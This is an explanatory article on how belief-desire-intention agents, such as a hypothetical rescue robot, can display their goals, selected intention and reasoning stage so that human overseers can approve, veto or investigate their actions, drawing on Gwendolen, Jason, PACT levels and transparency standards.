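# How an autonomous agent can report its goals, its current intention and its stage of reasoning

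## Agents with explicit goals and intentions

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions without a person directing each one. Unmanned aircraft, satellites and search-and-rescue robots can be agents, and so can software that does not act on the physical world. An overseer is anyone who monitors an agent, approves what it is about to do, interrupts it, or investigates afterwards what went wrong. Engineers can build some agents so that an overseer can see, while the agent runs, which goals it holds, which intention it is acting on and which stage of its reasoning it has reached. A state report is a display of these three things. *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis and Fisher, 2020) describes the approach for agents whose key decisions are made in a separate, symbolic part of the program.

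Suppose a rescue robot in a collapsed building drives up to a heap of rubble and stops. A firefighter a few metres away cannot tell whether it is mapping the area or about to clear the heap, because in both cases it would begin by standing still with its sensors pointed at the stones. She can walk past if it is mapping, but should step back if it is about to clear the heap. The robot's goal, such as having the whole floor searched for survivors, would explain why it is there, but fits mapping and clearing equally well. Its intention would show which of the two it has committed to. Its stage of reasoning would show whether it has made that choice yet, and so whether there is still time to stop it before the arm moves.

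### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

A state report is easiest to produce for a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, because programmers give it an explicit store for each of the three. The terms come from everyday talk about people, but in a BDI program they name data structures, and using them doesn't imply that the robot has a mind.

A belief is a statement that the agent stores as true about the world or about itself. The robot might store `rubble` (there is rubble ahead) and `arm_free` (its arm is holding nothing). *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes an agent's beliefs as probably incomplete and possibly incorrect. For example, a robot with dust on its camera may well store `rubble` when it is facing a pile of blankets.

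A goal is a state of affairs that the agent is set to bring about, such as `floor_searched`. Goals take the place of the "desires" in "belief-desire-intention" (BDI). *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) allows an agent's desires to conflict, but requires its goals to be consistent and the agent to believe it can achieve them.

A plan is a stored recipe. It consists of the event it answers, the condition under which it applies, and the steps to take. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an agent with the goal of eating. If the agent believes that it has money and no food, its plan is to get to the shop, buy food, get home, eat, and record the belief that it has eaten. In a similar notation, the rescue robot could have two plans for the moment when it comes to believe that there is rubble ahead:

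```
map_area
   +Belief(rubble) : Belief(not mapped)
        <-  Action(scan_heap),
            +Belief(mapped).

clear_area
   +Belief(rubble) : Belief(arm_free)
        <-  Goal(heap_in_reach),
            Action(lift_stones),
            +Belief(cleared).
```

The event comes before the colon, the condition between the colon and the arrow, and the steps after the arrow. A plus sign marks the addition of a belief. Some steps are actions, which the agent hands to another part of the robot, such as the arm controller. Others are further goals, which need another plan. If the robot has not yet mapped the heap and its arm is free, both plans apply and it has to choose between them. The robot stores `mapped` when it reaches the last line of either plan, but neither plan includes a step to check the map.

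An intention is a goal or event that the agent has committed to handling, together with the plan steps it has chosen for it so far. The robot always has the plan `clear_area` stored, but it forms an intention only when it adopts that plan for this particular heap. The intention then contains the event, `rubble`, and the remaining steps. It may have gaps, because the robot does not choose a plan for `heap_in_reach` until it reaches that step. An overseer who looked at the intention before then could see that the robot is going to lift stones, but not from which side it will approach them.

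An agent can hold several intentions at once. The robot may be partway through searching the next room and due to recharge its battery while it deals with the rubble. The selected intention is the one it is working on in the current cycle. If the robot listed all its intentions, the firefighter would have to guess which one explains why it has stopped.

### From a theory of human planning to software

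The idea that intentions should be treated separately comes from philosophy. Bratman (1987) argued that intentions have a role distinct from that of beliefs and desires, to which most philosophical theories had thought they could be reduced. On his account, intentions are elements of partial plans, and once a person has such a plan, it shapes what she goes on to think about.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, brought this account into AI. They describe an agent who plans to attend a meeting and so no longer needs to keep weighing up whether to go. She works out how to get there on time, ignores options that would make her miss it, and arranges other things on the assumption that she will be there. This saves effort, which matters because the world can change while she thinks. The agent must also be able to revise its plans, so their design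 includes an override that makes it reconsider a plan when certain problems or opportunities arise.

This stability also makes an intention worth showing. If the robot chose anew between mapping and clearing at every moment, seeing its current choice would give the firefighter little idea of what it would do over the next ten seconds.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, turned the theory first into a formal logic and then into a software architecture. In *BDI Agents* (1995), they use air-traffic management to argue that an agent needs all three stores. A system that receives wind readings only from some aircraft, at some places and times, has to keep a picture of the world between readings (beliefs). It needs a record of what it is supposed to achieve (desires). It also has to remember what it has decided (intentions), because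 recalculating everything at each step is impractical and following a course blindly to the end is risky. Their system OASIS, then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at a time. The agent that set the landing order kept to it until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer meet its assigned time, so a change in the wind did not by itself make the agent reconsider the order.

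Other agents may hold their intentions more or less firmly, and Rao and Georgeff distinguish three degrees. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change and drops commitments accordingly, while an open-minded agent also drops them when its desires change. If the control room withdraws the goal of searching a floor while a robot is clearing rubble to search it, an open-minded robot could stop clearing, whereas a single-minded one would carry on. Both robots would have shown the same intention just before the goal was withdrawn, so an overseer also needs to know the commitment rule to predict what happens next.

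An agent can also intend an action without intending its side effects. In the 1991 logic, an agent can intend to have a tooth filled without intending the pain, even if it believes that a filling always hurts. Likewise, a robot can intend to clear a heap without intending to raise dust or send stones sliding off the far side, even if it has stored the belief that both will happen. A report that lists only the robot's intentions will therefore omit these effects, which may be what the firefighter most needs to know.

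The most important decision for state reports in Rao and Georgeff's 1995 paper is to store beliefs, desires and intentions as separate data structures. A system can fit the BDI description without them, but Rao and Georgeff included them because identifiable beliefs, desires and intentions are useful when a system has to communicate with people or other software. They also expected such systems to be easier to build, maintain and verify. Rao (1996) noted that working BDI systems had tended to hold the three attitudes as data structures, and gave a formal account of AgentSpeak(L), a programming language for such systems. Without those structures, a reporting system would have to infer the agent's intentions from its behaviour, as in the firefighter example.

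### The reasoning cycle

A BDI agent repeats a fixed series of stages called its reasoning cycle. In the 1995 version, the agent reads the events that have arrived, generates options, adopts some of them as intentions and executes an action if one is due. It then collects new events and drops whatever it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

Dennis and Fisher work with Gwendolen, a language that descends from AgentSpeak by way of another language, Jason. Its cycle takes in perceptions and messages, selects intentions and plans, and executes steps. If one separates the search for suitable plans from the choice among them, that makes six stages. The cycle is a loop, so any of them could come first in the list. For the robot at the heap, one turn might go like this:

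1. **Perceive.** The robot updates its beliefs from its sensors. It adds `rubble`, and the new belief counts as an event that needs handling.
2. **Process messages.** The control room has asked for the battery level, which gives the robot a second thing to deal with.
3. **Select an intention.** The robot could continue its search, answer the control room or deal with the rubble. It selects the rubble.
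4. **Find the plans that apply.** It looks for plans that answer the event `rubble` and checks their conditions against its beliefs. Both `map_area` and `clear_area` pass.
5. **Choose a plan.** If the rule is to take the first plan on the list, the robot takes `map_area` and adds its steps to the intention.
6. **Execute a step.** The robot sends the command `scan_heap` to its scanner.

The loop then begins again. On the next turn the robot may select the message from the control room, in which case the rubble intention stays in the store with one step left. The robot does nothing that the firefighter could see until the sixth stage. If she learned only that its current intention concerned the rubble, she would not know whether it was still looking for a plan or had already chosen `clear_area` and was about to reach for the first stone. Gwendolen has a full formal semantics, which defines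 the boundaries between its stages exactly.

### One symbolic agent among other modules

Beliefs and plans are not suited to programming every part of a rescue robot. Keeping an arm steady requires continuous control, and recognising rubble in a camera image usually requires a learned classifier. Fisher and colleagues describe a common solution, a layered or hybrid architecture. It has hardware at the bottom, control systems that may include neural networks in the middle, and an agent that makes the high-level choices at the top. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, the agent picks a destination and the autopilot can then fly there by itself. The agent becomes involved again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens.

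Dennis, in a later paper also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, applies the same design to a search-and-rescue rover. The rover has a vision system for navigation, an infrared sensor for heat that might come from a trapped person, a route planner and a battery monitor. Two BDI agents make the decisions. One selects the rover's next target, either a place to search or the charging point. The other chooses and executes the routes, and notifies the first when the battery needs recharging. So a real robot may have more than one set of intentions to report.

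The agent in such a system rarely works with raw sensor values. Other modules turn the readings into simple facts, often yes-or-no facts such as whether the battery is below its threshold, and the agent stores these as beliefs. Dennis illustrates this simplification with an agent that has two plans: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is a path. With two facts there are only four possible situations, so a person can check them all. If the programmer has given the plans the wrong priority, the check can reveal that the agent will drive on when it believes there is both an obstacle and a path. The two rubble plans carry the same risk. If `clear_area` came first, the robot would start lifting stones from a heap it had never mapped.

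People can read the agent's decisions because it chooses among a small number of options that a programmer has written down and named, using stores that a display can also consult. There is some evidence that people find plans easier to work with than ordinary code. Rao and Georgeff report that when plans replaced Fortran rules in an air-combat simulator, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. This is the developers' own account of one system, and it concerns people editing plans at a desk, so it is little evidence of how well a firefighter could understand a plan in a few seconds.

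The other modules stay as hard to interpret as before. A state report can show that the robot believes `rubble`, but not what in the image led the classifier to that answer. Even so, the division helps with a question that investigators often ask. Fisher and colleagues distinguish an agent that chooses an option it believes to be dangerous from one that chooses a dangerous option because its beliefs about the world are wrong. If the robot lifts a slab with someone underneath, its stored beliefs would show whether it had registered a person there. A system trained to go straight from sensor input to motor command may have no such record.

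Most agents in use today are language-model agents, which have no stores of this kind. In these agents, a program runs a language model in a loop, passes it instructions and carries out its tool calls. A BDI agent's interpreter takes the next step from the selected intention. A language model can write out a goal and a list of steps that look much like an intention, but no comparable mechanism forces it to follow them. What is true of BDI agents may therefore not be true of language-model agents.

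## Choosing what to show an overseer

A BDI agent may store hundreds of beliefs and several intentions, and it can change them many times a second. Nobody could read all of that while the robot works, so its designer must choose what to display. The choice depends on what the overseer can do. The firefighter at the heap might forbid the robot to lift stones, stop it partway through, give it a different goal or drive it herself, and she needs different information for each.

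Showing an overseer an agent's internal state can give her time to object to a bad choice before the agent acts on it. If she sees only the action, she learns of the choice when it is already having effects. The display helps only if it is accurate, she has enough time to read it, and she can stop the agent. She also has to recognise that the choice is bad. For example, she won't see the danger in `clear_area` if she doesn't know that the heap being cleared is holding up a wall.

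Some oversight works without a report of the agent's state. An emergency stop halts a robot whatever it intends, and a limit on the strength of its arm protects people even when nobody is watching. If mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, watching the agent's behaviour may be enough. A state report is most useful where the agent can quickly do something that a person can't reverse.

### What each kind of oversight needs

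An overseer who approves actions in advance mainly needs to see the agent's intention, since the same goal can fit both a right plan and a wrong one. If a control room has to agree before a robot moves any rubble, the steps left in the robot's intention would show whether it has the right goal but the wrong plan. The control room can't learn this from the robot's behaviour, because the robot hasn't done anything yet.

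Monitoring takes longer, and much of it is working out whether anything is wrong. A robot that stands still could be scanning the heap, waiting for a reply from the control room, or stuck because none of its plans applies. These look the same until the scan should have finished, which may take minutes. Showing the stage of reasoning helps to distinguish them. A stuck robot repeatedly looks for a plan and finds none, while a scanning robot has already sent its command. The stage alone can mislead, though, because the reasoning cycle keeps running even when the robot makes no progress, so it helps to also show how long the selected intention has gone without completing a step.

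A wrong goal is the hardest error to spot from outside. If someone in the control room enters the second floor instead of the third, the robot will search the second floor and appear to be doing everything right. The mistake might come out only when the robot reports that it has finished. By then it has used up its battery, and a trapped person may have run out of time. A list of the robot's goals shows the error at once. After the overseer corrects the goal, she should also check the intentions, since a single-minded agent may go on with a plan it adopted for the old goal.

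To interrupt the robot safely, the overseer needs to know both its intention and its stage of reasoning. Before the robot executes a step, it can drop `clear_area` without having moved anything. Once it has passed `lift_stones` to the arm controller, deleting the intention may not stop the arm, and cutting the power could drop a slab on anyone underneath. Without a report of both, the overseer would first see that the robot was acting when the arm moved, which is too late to interrupt it safely.

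When a person takes over the controls, the display should show all three items and also the robot's other intentions, which a state report normally leaves out. For example, the robot may have been due to recharge when it selected the rubble intention. If the person sees only the selected intention, she won't find out about the battery until the robot stops in a corridor.

An investigator arrives after the robot has acted. A crushed cabinet could result from a wrong goal, a wrong plan, or a good plan that the arm carried out badly. The robot's goals, intention and stage of reasoning just before the accident could show which it was, but only if the robot recorded them.

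### Time for a veto

An overseer without time to approve every action may still be able to veto a few. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (Taylor, Brown and Dickson, 2002) describes a scale of autonomy called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), which comes from a British military project on computer assistance for fast-jet pilots. The pilot agrees in advance, task by task, how much the computer may do by itself. The last column below adds what the pilot would need to see at each level.

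| Level | Who decides | What the pilot needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| 0, commanded | The pilot has full authority | Nothing about the computer's choices |
| 1, at call | The pilot, with advice on request | The advice, when the pilot asks for it |
| 2, advisory | The pilot, with advice | The advice, before deciding |
| 3, in support | The computer acts if the pilot authorises it | The proposed action, before authorising it |
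| 4, direct support | The computer acts unless the pilot revokes the action | The proposed action, early enough to revoke it |
| 5, automatic | The computer, though the pilot can interrupt | Whether the computer is in control, and any failure |

For level 4, Taylor and colleagues list only feedback on the action and warnings if it fails, although their prototype cockpit display has a place for showing advised actions ahead of time. Dennis and Fisher list a version of PACT that divides this level. At 4a the agent carries out its chosen action if a person approves, and at 4b it does so unless a person objects. Under 4b the agent has to display its intention before acting, for long enough that the person can read it and object.

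Suppose the robot completes ten reasoning cycles a second, and the firefighter needs five seconds to notice a message, read it, decide and press a button. The robot chooses a plan and executes a step within the same cycle, so it could start on `clear_area` less than a tenth of a second after choosing it. It would have gone through fifty cycles by the time she objected.

The robot doesn't have to stand still for the whole five seconds. The first step of `clear_area` only brings the heap within reach, and if that takes three seconds, she can read while the robot drives up. It then has to wait before lifting for whatever time is left:

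```
wait = response time + time to stop the robot - time until the arm moves
```

If the robot needs another 0.1 seconds to take in the veto, the wait is 5 + 0.1 − 3 = 2.1 seconds. If the result is negative, no wait is needed. But if five seconds is a typical response time, about half of all objections will come too late. A designer should base the wait on a slow response instead. If 95 per cent of responses come within nine seconds, the wait grows to 6.1 seconds.

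The selected intention can change with every cycle, so a screen that copied it could switch between the rubble, the battery and the search ten times a second. The screen should keep showing the intention that is open to veto until the time runs out. The robot keeps perceiving during the wait, so it may change its plan. If it does, the firefighter will have read about something the robot no longer intends to do, and the countdown should start again.

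At level 4b, silence counts as consent, and whether that is wise depends on why the person might be silent. Taylor and colleagues propose level 4 for recovering control of an aircraft when the pilot is unconscious or too disoriented to do it, so the lack of an answer is a reason to act. But a firefighter who doesn't answer has probably not looked at the screen. Level 4a would be safer for lifting stones, though the robot would then wait whenever she is busy.

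The level can also change during a mission. In one of Taylor and colleagues' examples, the computer may release chaff, which confuses enemy radar, by itself, but can drop to a lower level when less than 30 per cent of the chaff is left. An overseer therefore needs to see the current level next to the intention, so that she knows whether the action will go ahead if she does nothing.

### Intentions, reasons and expected outcomes

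The firefighter may also want to know why the robot chose to clear the heap and what it expects to happen. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, give a scheme for sorting this information. They took Endsley's theory of how people keep track of a changing situation, in which they perceive its elements, understand what these mean together and project what will happen next. They combined it with other work, including Rao and Georgeff's BDI framework, into a model with three levels of information about an agent:

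- **Level 1:** its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- **Level 2:** its reasoning, including the constraints it takes into account.
- **Level 3:** the outcomes it predicts, its likelihood of success and the uncertainty of these predictions.

The goals, selected intention and stage of reasoning mostly belong to level 1, which includes goals, intentions and the agent's current state. The stage also comes close to level 2 because it can show that the agent is comparing plans, but it doesn't give the reasons for the agent's choice. For a BDI agent, some of these reasons are easy to add. The display could show the condition that let the plan apply, for example "`clear_area`, because `arm_free`".

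Level 3, the projected outcome, is harder to report because nothing in the way the robot picks a plan predicts where the stones will roll. That prediction matters when an operator has to decide whether to veto an action. Chen and colleagues don't think an operator always needs all three of their levels, although in Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before. When time is short, the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome may be enough. A plain state report would give the firefighter the action and leave her to work out the outcome in the few seconds she has. Unless the designer adds a predictive model, the best substitute may be a fixed warning for each dangerous action, such as "stones may slide off the far side".

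*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a display with all three levels, used by a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Icons show the robot's current plan, the main factor behind it (saving time, for instance) and the effect it expects on its resources. The designers meant the soldiers to take this in at a glance because they also have to watch for threats.

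Chen and colleagues point out that more information usually means more work for the person reading it. They also don't expect it to make people trust the agent more, since a clear view of an unreliable agent should make them trust it less. They want people to accept the agent's good suggestions and override its bad ones. With a veto, the firefighter can err by stopping a sound plan or by letting a bad one through, and only experiments with users can show whether a given display reduces these errors.

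### Different audiences

The operator who can approve or stop the robot needs to see its selected intention and stage of reasoning while it is running, in words that she can act on. A bystander walking past the heap, who can't control the robot, needs to know that the arm is about to move and where to stand. A light or a spoken warning would be better for this than a list of goals. A developer may want everything, including the plans that the robot rejected and the condition each one failed to meet. An investigator needs the same detail, but in a record with reliable timestamps.

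One person can have several of these roles. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) cites interviews in which people moved between roles and took up viewpoints other than their own. The firefighter is a bystander who becomes an operator if someone hands her the controls. If the bystander's warning and the operator's screen use different words for the same intention, she will have to learn the operator's terms during an emergency.

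IEEE 7001-2021 is the engineering association IEEE's standard for the transparency of autonomous systems (IEEE, 2021). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which sets out transparency requirements for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The list omits developers because they are among the people who have to apply the standard. For each group, an assessor scores a system from 0 (no transparency) to 5 by checking whether it demonstrably has the property that a level requires. The information must also be honest, so a display that invented a plausible intention would not comply.

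In Winikoff and colleagues' summary of the levels for users, level 1 requires general information on how the system works, and level 2 requires that information in interactive form. At level 3 the user can ask why the system did something, and at level 4 what it would do in another situation. Level 5 is continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. No level exactly matches a live state report. On this summary, a robot with a good interactive manual could reach level 2 without ever showing what it was about to do. A state report could help a robot reach levels 3 and 5, but the report would also have to give reasons.

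Winfield and colleagues describe different requirements for the other groups. Those for the public start with a rule that people should be unlikely to mistake the system for anything but a machine, and later include warnings about the data it collects. Certifiers need evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system and, at higher levels, the source code and the materials to repeat the tests. Investigators need a record of the events that led up to an accident and, ideally, of the decisions inside the machine. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that they need this because the simple recorders in driverless cars had shown investigators what went wrong but not why.

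### From needs to requirements

In the European Union, some overseers will be legally entitled to usable information. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, and correctly interpret, disregard or override its output. The overseer must also be able to use a stop button or something similar to halt the system in a safe state.

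The article does not mention goals, intentions or stages of reasoning, and a provider might comply by other means. But a state report could help a provider meet several of these duties. The stage helps an overseer notice that the robot is stuck, and from the intention she can see what she would be overriding. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A state report could worsen this tendency, because a name such as `clear_area` may make a plan look more carefully considered than it is.

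These duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and a year later for others. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Winikoff and colleagues' scoresheet is more specific than the article or the standard, neither of which specifies exactly what to put on a screen. Before filling it in, an assessor works out who the stakeholders are, what they want to achieve, what could go wrong and how much risk is acceptable. The assessor then records whether the code and the developers are accessible, how reliable the explanations are and what makes them so, and whether users can learn how the system works and how well it works. For explanations of particular decisions,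 the assessor also records the concepts they use (beliefs, goals and actions, for example), the questions they can answer, and whether the system generates them automatically.

Winikoff and colleagues filled in the sheet for six systems. One was a BDI simulation of drones on a search-and-rescue task, which generated explanations automatically from its logs. A service robot with a planner also kept reliable logs, but its developers had to put the explanations together by hand. That would be fast enough for an investigator who has a week, but too slow to help the firefighter.

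A designer can also use the sheet in advance, by ticking what a future system must have. For the rescue robot, the ticked items would include the concepts of goals, actions and beliefs, high reliability, automatic generation and the question "Will you?", which is about what the robot expects to do next. Intentions and stages of reasoning have no box, so they would have to go under "other". The sheet also has no place for timing, which a veto depends on, so the designer would have to add a requirement such as "show any intention that includes `lift_stones` at least nine seconds before the arm moves". Winikoff and colleagues suggest using the sheet for specification but leave testing this use to future work, and nobody else had used the sheet when they published it.

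### When to show the report

A report that is always on display can reveal an error nobody suspects, such as a search of the wrong floor. But it takes up attention all day when it is useful only for a few moments, and people may stop looking at it. Showing the report on request avoids this and suits developers and investigators, who know what to ask. But an overseer with a veto may not know there is anything to ask about until it is too late to use the veto.

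An agent could also explain itself when it does something surprising. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 volunteers from academic institutions about a kitchen robot. The volunteers saw a still picture and read about unexpected actions. In one example, the robot was told to put cups in the dishwasher but opened the dishwasher before going to the table. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds that a volunteer wanted an explanation by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6), which would raise an even chance to about 77 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably larger than this interval because the 120 answers came from only 33 people.

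The volunteers also rated the usefulness of different explanations from 1 to 5. Naming only the robot's goal averaged 1.6, and naming only an action averaged 1.5. A long list of current intentions averaged 3.3, and the key facts behind the action averaged 4.4. This suggests that a puzzled person wants some of the reasoning from Chen and colleagues' level 2 along with the intention. The volunteers already knew the robot's task and were not responsible for stopping it, so goals may still be useful to an overseer.

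Wang and colleagues turn the finding into a rule. The robot keeps a list of the actions that a person expects to follow each action. If its next action isn't on the list, it explains the action and adds it to the list to avoid explaining the same sequence again. This would reduce interruptions in a kitchen. In a collapsed building, however, the robot might explain the first time it drove up to a heap and lifted stones, then do the same at the next heap without explaining, even if that heap was holding up a wall. The rule would also miss the search of the wrong floor, where each action follows the last as expected. To help an overseer catch such errors, the goal and the selected intention need a small permanent place on the screen, and any action open to veto needs an alert, whether or not it is surprising.

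## Reading the goals, intention and stage from a running agent

To build a state report, a programmer has to know where the running agent keeps each item. In Gwendolen, the language that Dennis and Fisher use, the interpreter (the program that runs the reasoning cycle) holds the selected intention in a single field. The goals are spread across all the agent's intentions, and the stage is the interpreter's position in its own loop. *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, gives a simplified semantics (rules that define how each stage changes the agent's state) for Gwendolen.

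### The state and the five stages

In this semantics, the state of an agent is a tuple of four items, ⟨i, I, B, A⟩:

- *i* is the current intention, which this report calls the selected intention.
- *I* is the queue of other intentions.
- *B* is the set of beliefs.
- *A* is the set of plans that apply to the current intention.

An intention is a stack of pairs, each made up of an event and a step. The event shows what the step is for. The agent always works on the top pair. When it has registered an event but has no plan for it, the symbol ε ("no plan yet") takes the place of the step, so a newly noticed heap is the single pair `(+rubble, ε)`. If the robot then chose `clear_area`, the intention would become:

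```
(+rubble, +!heap_in_reach)     top
(+rubble, lift_stones)
(+rubble, +cleared)            bottom
```

The sign `+!` marks a goal that the agent is to adopt. The interpreter goes through five stages in a fixed order and makes one change to the state in each:

- **A: select an intention.** A selection function makes one intention current. Programmers can write their own function. The default moves the current intention to the back of the queue and takes the one at the front.
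- **B: generate the applicable plans.** If the top pair has no plan yet, the interpreter collects the plans that answer its event and whose conditions follow from the agent's beliefs and goals. If the pair already has a step, the only option is to carry on with it.
- **C: choose a plan.** A second function picks one of these options, by default the first in the order of the program. The steps of the plan replace the top pair, and each step is paired with the event.
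- **D: process the top step.** If the step is an action, the agent carries it out and removes the pair. If it adds or removes a belief, the agent changes *B* and creates a new intention, so that other plans can respond to the change. If it is a goal that the agent believes it has already achieved, the agent removes the pair. Otherwise it puts a new pair, `(+!goal, ε)`, on top and leaves the old one underneath.
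- **E: perceive.** The interpreter compares the sensor readings with the beliefs. It creates an intention to add each new fact and an intention to remove each belief that the sensors no longer support.

The old pair stays underneath, so the agent checks a goal again after carrying out a plan for it. If the robot has driven forward and still doesn't believe that the heap is in reach, it adopts `heap_in_reach` again. A goal that keeps returning to the top of the same intention is a sign that the plan runs without achieving the goal.

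The simplified semantics leaves out several features of the full language. The implementation has a sixth stage for messages. It can also suspend an intention, lock one so that it stays current, drop goals and put the agent to sleep. A display for a real robot needs labels for these as well.

### Two cycles of the rescue robot

This table shows a constructed example. The robot is searching a floor and has just come to believe there is rubble ahead. It has two intentions, one for the search and one for the rubble, and the search intention is current when cycle 1 begins. Each row shows the state after the stage finishes. The beliefs are `rubble` and `arm_free` throughout, so the table omits *B*. New intentions join the back of the queue.

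| Cycle and stage | Current intention *i*, top pair first | Queue *I* | Plans *A* | State report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | `(+rubble, ε)` | search | none | Rubble: no plan yet |
| 1B | `(+rubble, ε)` | search | `map_area`, `clear_area` | Rubble: could map or clear the heap |
| 1C | `(+rubble, scan_heap)`, `(+rubble, +mapped)` | search | none | Rubble: will map the heap, about to scan |
| 1D | `(+rubble, +mapped)` | search | none | Rubble: mapping the heap, scan command sent |
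| 1E | `(+rubble, +mapped)` | search, battery | none | Rubble: mapping the heap, sensors read |
| 2A | `(+!floor_searched, listen)`, `(+!floor_searched, next_room)`, `(start, +!floor_searched)` | battery, rubble | none | Search: selected |
| 2B | as in 2A | battery, rubble | carry on | Search: continuing its plan |
| 2C | as in 2A | battery, rubble | none | Search: about to listen for voices |
| 2D | `(+!floor_searched, next_room)`, `(start, +!floor_searched)` | battery, rubble | none | Search: listening for voices |
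| 2E | as in 2D | battery, rubble | none | Search: listening for voices, sensors read |

Between 1A and 1C the robot has decided what to pursue but not how, so the firefighter has no plan to object to yet. After 1C the robot has a plan, and the next change of state sends the scan command. If the first step of a plan is dangerous, a veto has to take effect between C and D.

The second cycle shows why the report needs the stage as a separate item. The tuple is the same after 2A and 2C, but after 2A the robot still has two stages to go before it acts, while after 2C it acts next.

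At ten cycles a second, a stage lasts 20 milliseconds on average, which is too short for anyone to read. The stage becomes useful to a person when something holds the agent there, such as software that waits between C and D until the veto period ends. A summary over many cycles is also useful, for example "no plan found in the last 50 attempts".

The wording should make clear whether the agent is about to do something or has done it. "Execute" could mean that the robot will send the command next or that it has just sent it, and a veto can still prevent the action only in the first case.

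### Where to find each item

A reporting program for Gwendolen could do the following after every stage:

```
goals    = every g for which the event +!g appears in i or in I
selected = i
stage    = the stage that has just finished
send (cycle number, time, goals, selected, stage)
```

The first line has to search every stack because, as Koeman and colleagues explain, Gwendolen infers an agent's goals from the events in all its intentions. In the table, this search finds `floor_searched` in every row, including those where the robot is dealing with the rubble. But the rubble intention doesn't serve that goal. It responds to a belief and has no goal behind it, at least until the robot adopts one such as `heap_in_reach`. A display that put "Goal: search the floor" directly above "Now: mapping the heap" would suggest a connection the program doesn't contain. Showing the event would be more accurate,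 as in "Now: mapping the heap, because there is rubble ahead".

The search can also miss goals. A Gwendolen agent starts with one intention, `(start, +!goal)`, for each goal its programmer gave it. The goal is a step in that intention and becomes an event only when the agent processes it in stage D. A robot that starts with three unachieved goals would therefore show only one of them after its first cycle. An overseer who wants to catch a wrong floor number before the robot sets off needs to see all three, so the program should also look for goals among the steps and list them as "not started".

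The selected intention is easier to read, since it is *i*. It can be empty after stage D if the agent has just processed the last step. The display could then show "finished" for a moment, because a blank line might look like a fault.

The stage is a program counter, the interpreter's record of how far it has got. It isn't stored in the tuple, so the reporting code has to sit inside the interpreter. Koeman and colleagues put logging commands in the code for the individual stages, to store a record for answering questions afterwards. The stage code belongs to a toolkit that several BDI languages share. When they switched the logging on for a second language, a BDI library for Python, it worked without changes, but the output was harder to read because nobody had written a readable format for that language's plans. They also need a dictionary for each application to produce sentences for users.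 For instance, it turns `state(X)` into "the robot is in state X".

### The cycle in Jason

Jason is a widely used extension of AgentSpeak. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) defines AgentSpeak's reasoning cycle in nine steps. The agent processes a message, selects an event, retrieves the plans written for that event, checks which of them apply, selects one and adds it to its intentions. It then selects an intention, executes it and clears away anything that has finished. In these semantics, the current step is part of the agent's formal state, so a program reporting the agent's stage of reasoning would have a defined item to read.

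A Gwendolen agent selects an intention and then looks for a plan for it. An AgentSpeak agent first chooses a plan for an event and then selects an intention to execute, which may not be the one that contains the new plan. In AgentSpeak, the robot could therefore choose `clear_area` for the rubble and spend the rest of the cycle listening for voices. If the screen showed "plan chosen: clear the heap" and "now executing: listen", both lines would be true, but the firefighter might conclude that the robot had changed its mind. The display has to name the intention that each line belongs to.

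This order can also leave more time for a veto, since a plan may wait several cycles after the agent chooses it. A Jason agent carries out only one action per cycle, so it usually has several intentions waiting (*Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, 2016). Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker note in *Designing a source-level debugger for cognitive agent programs* (2017) that Jason may execute an intention it selected many cycles earlier. They recommend displaying the intention stack to help people follow these jumps in execution.

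An AgentSpeak agent can also skip steps. If there is no event to handle, it goes straight to selecting an intention. If no plan applies to an event, a setting in Jason determines whether the agent discards the event or puts it at the end of the event queue. If the event goes back into the queue, the display will repeatedly show the robot looking for a plan. If the robot discards the event, the rubble disappears from the display after one attempt, and the robot seems to have nothing to do. The display should therefore keep a message such as "no plan found for rubble" on screen for a while.

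Other languages divide the cycle differently. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026), the agent first drops the goals it has achieved, then handles an event, then executes a step in each cycle. A single new belief can change all of the agent's intentions, so a report of only the selected intention could miss most of the effect. A designer should take the stage names from the interpreter that the robot runs.

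### Jason's tools for inspection

A Jason program can look up its own goals and intentions. According to Jason's reference pages, a goal counts as a desire if it is in an unhandled event or in one of the agent's intentions. It counts as intended only if the agent has a plan for it in an intention. A display could use this difference to separate the goals the agent is working on from those it has only registered. According to Jason's *Class intention*, another command returns an intention's number, state and whole stack.

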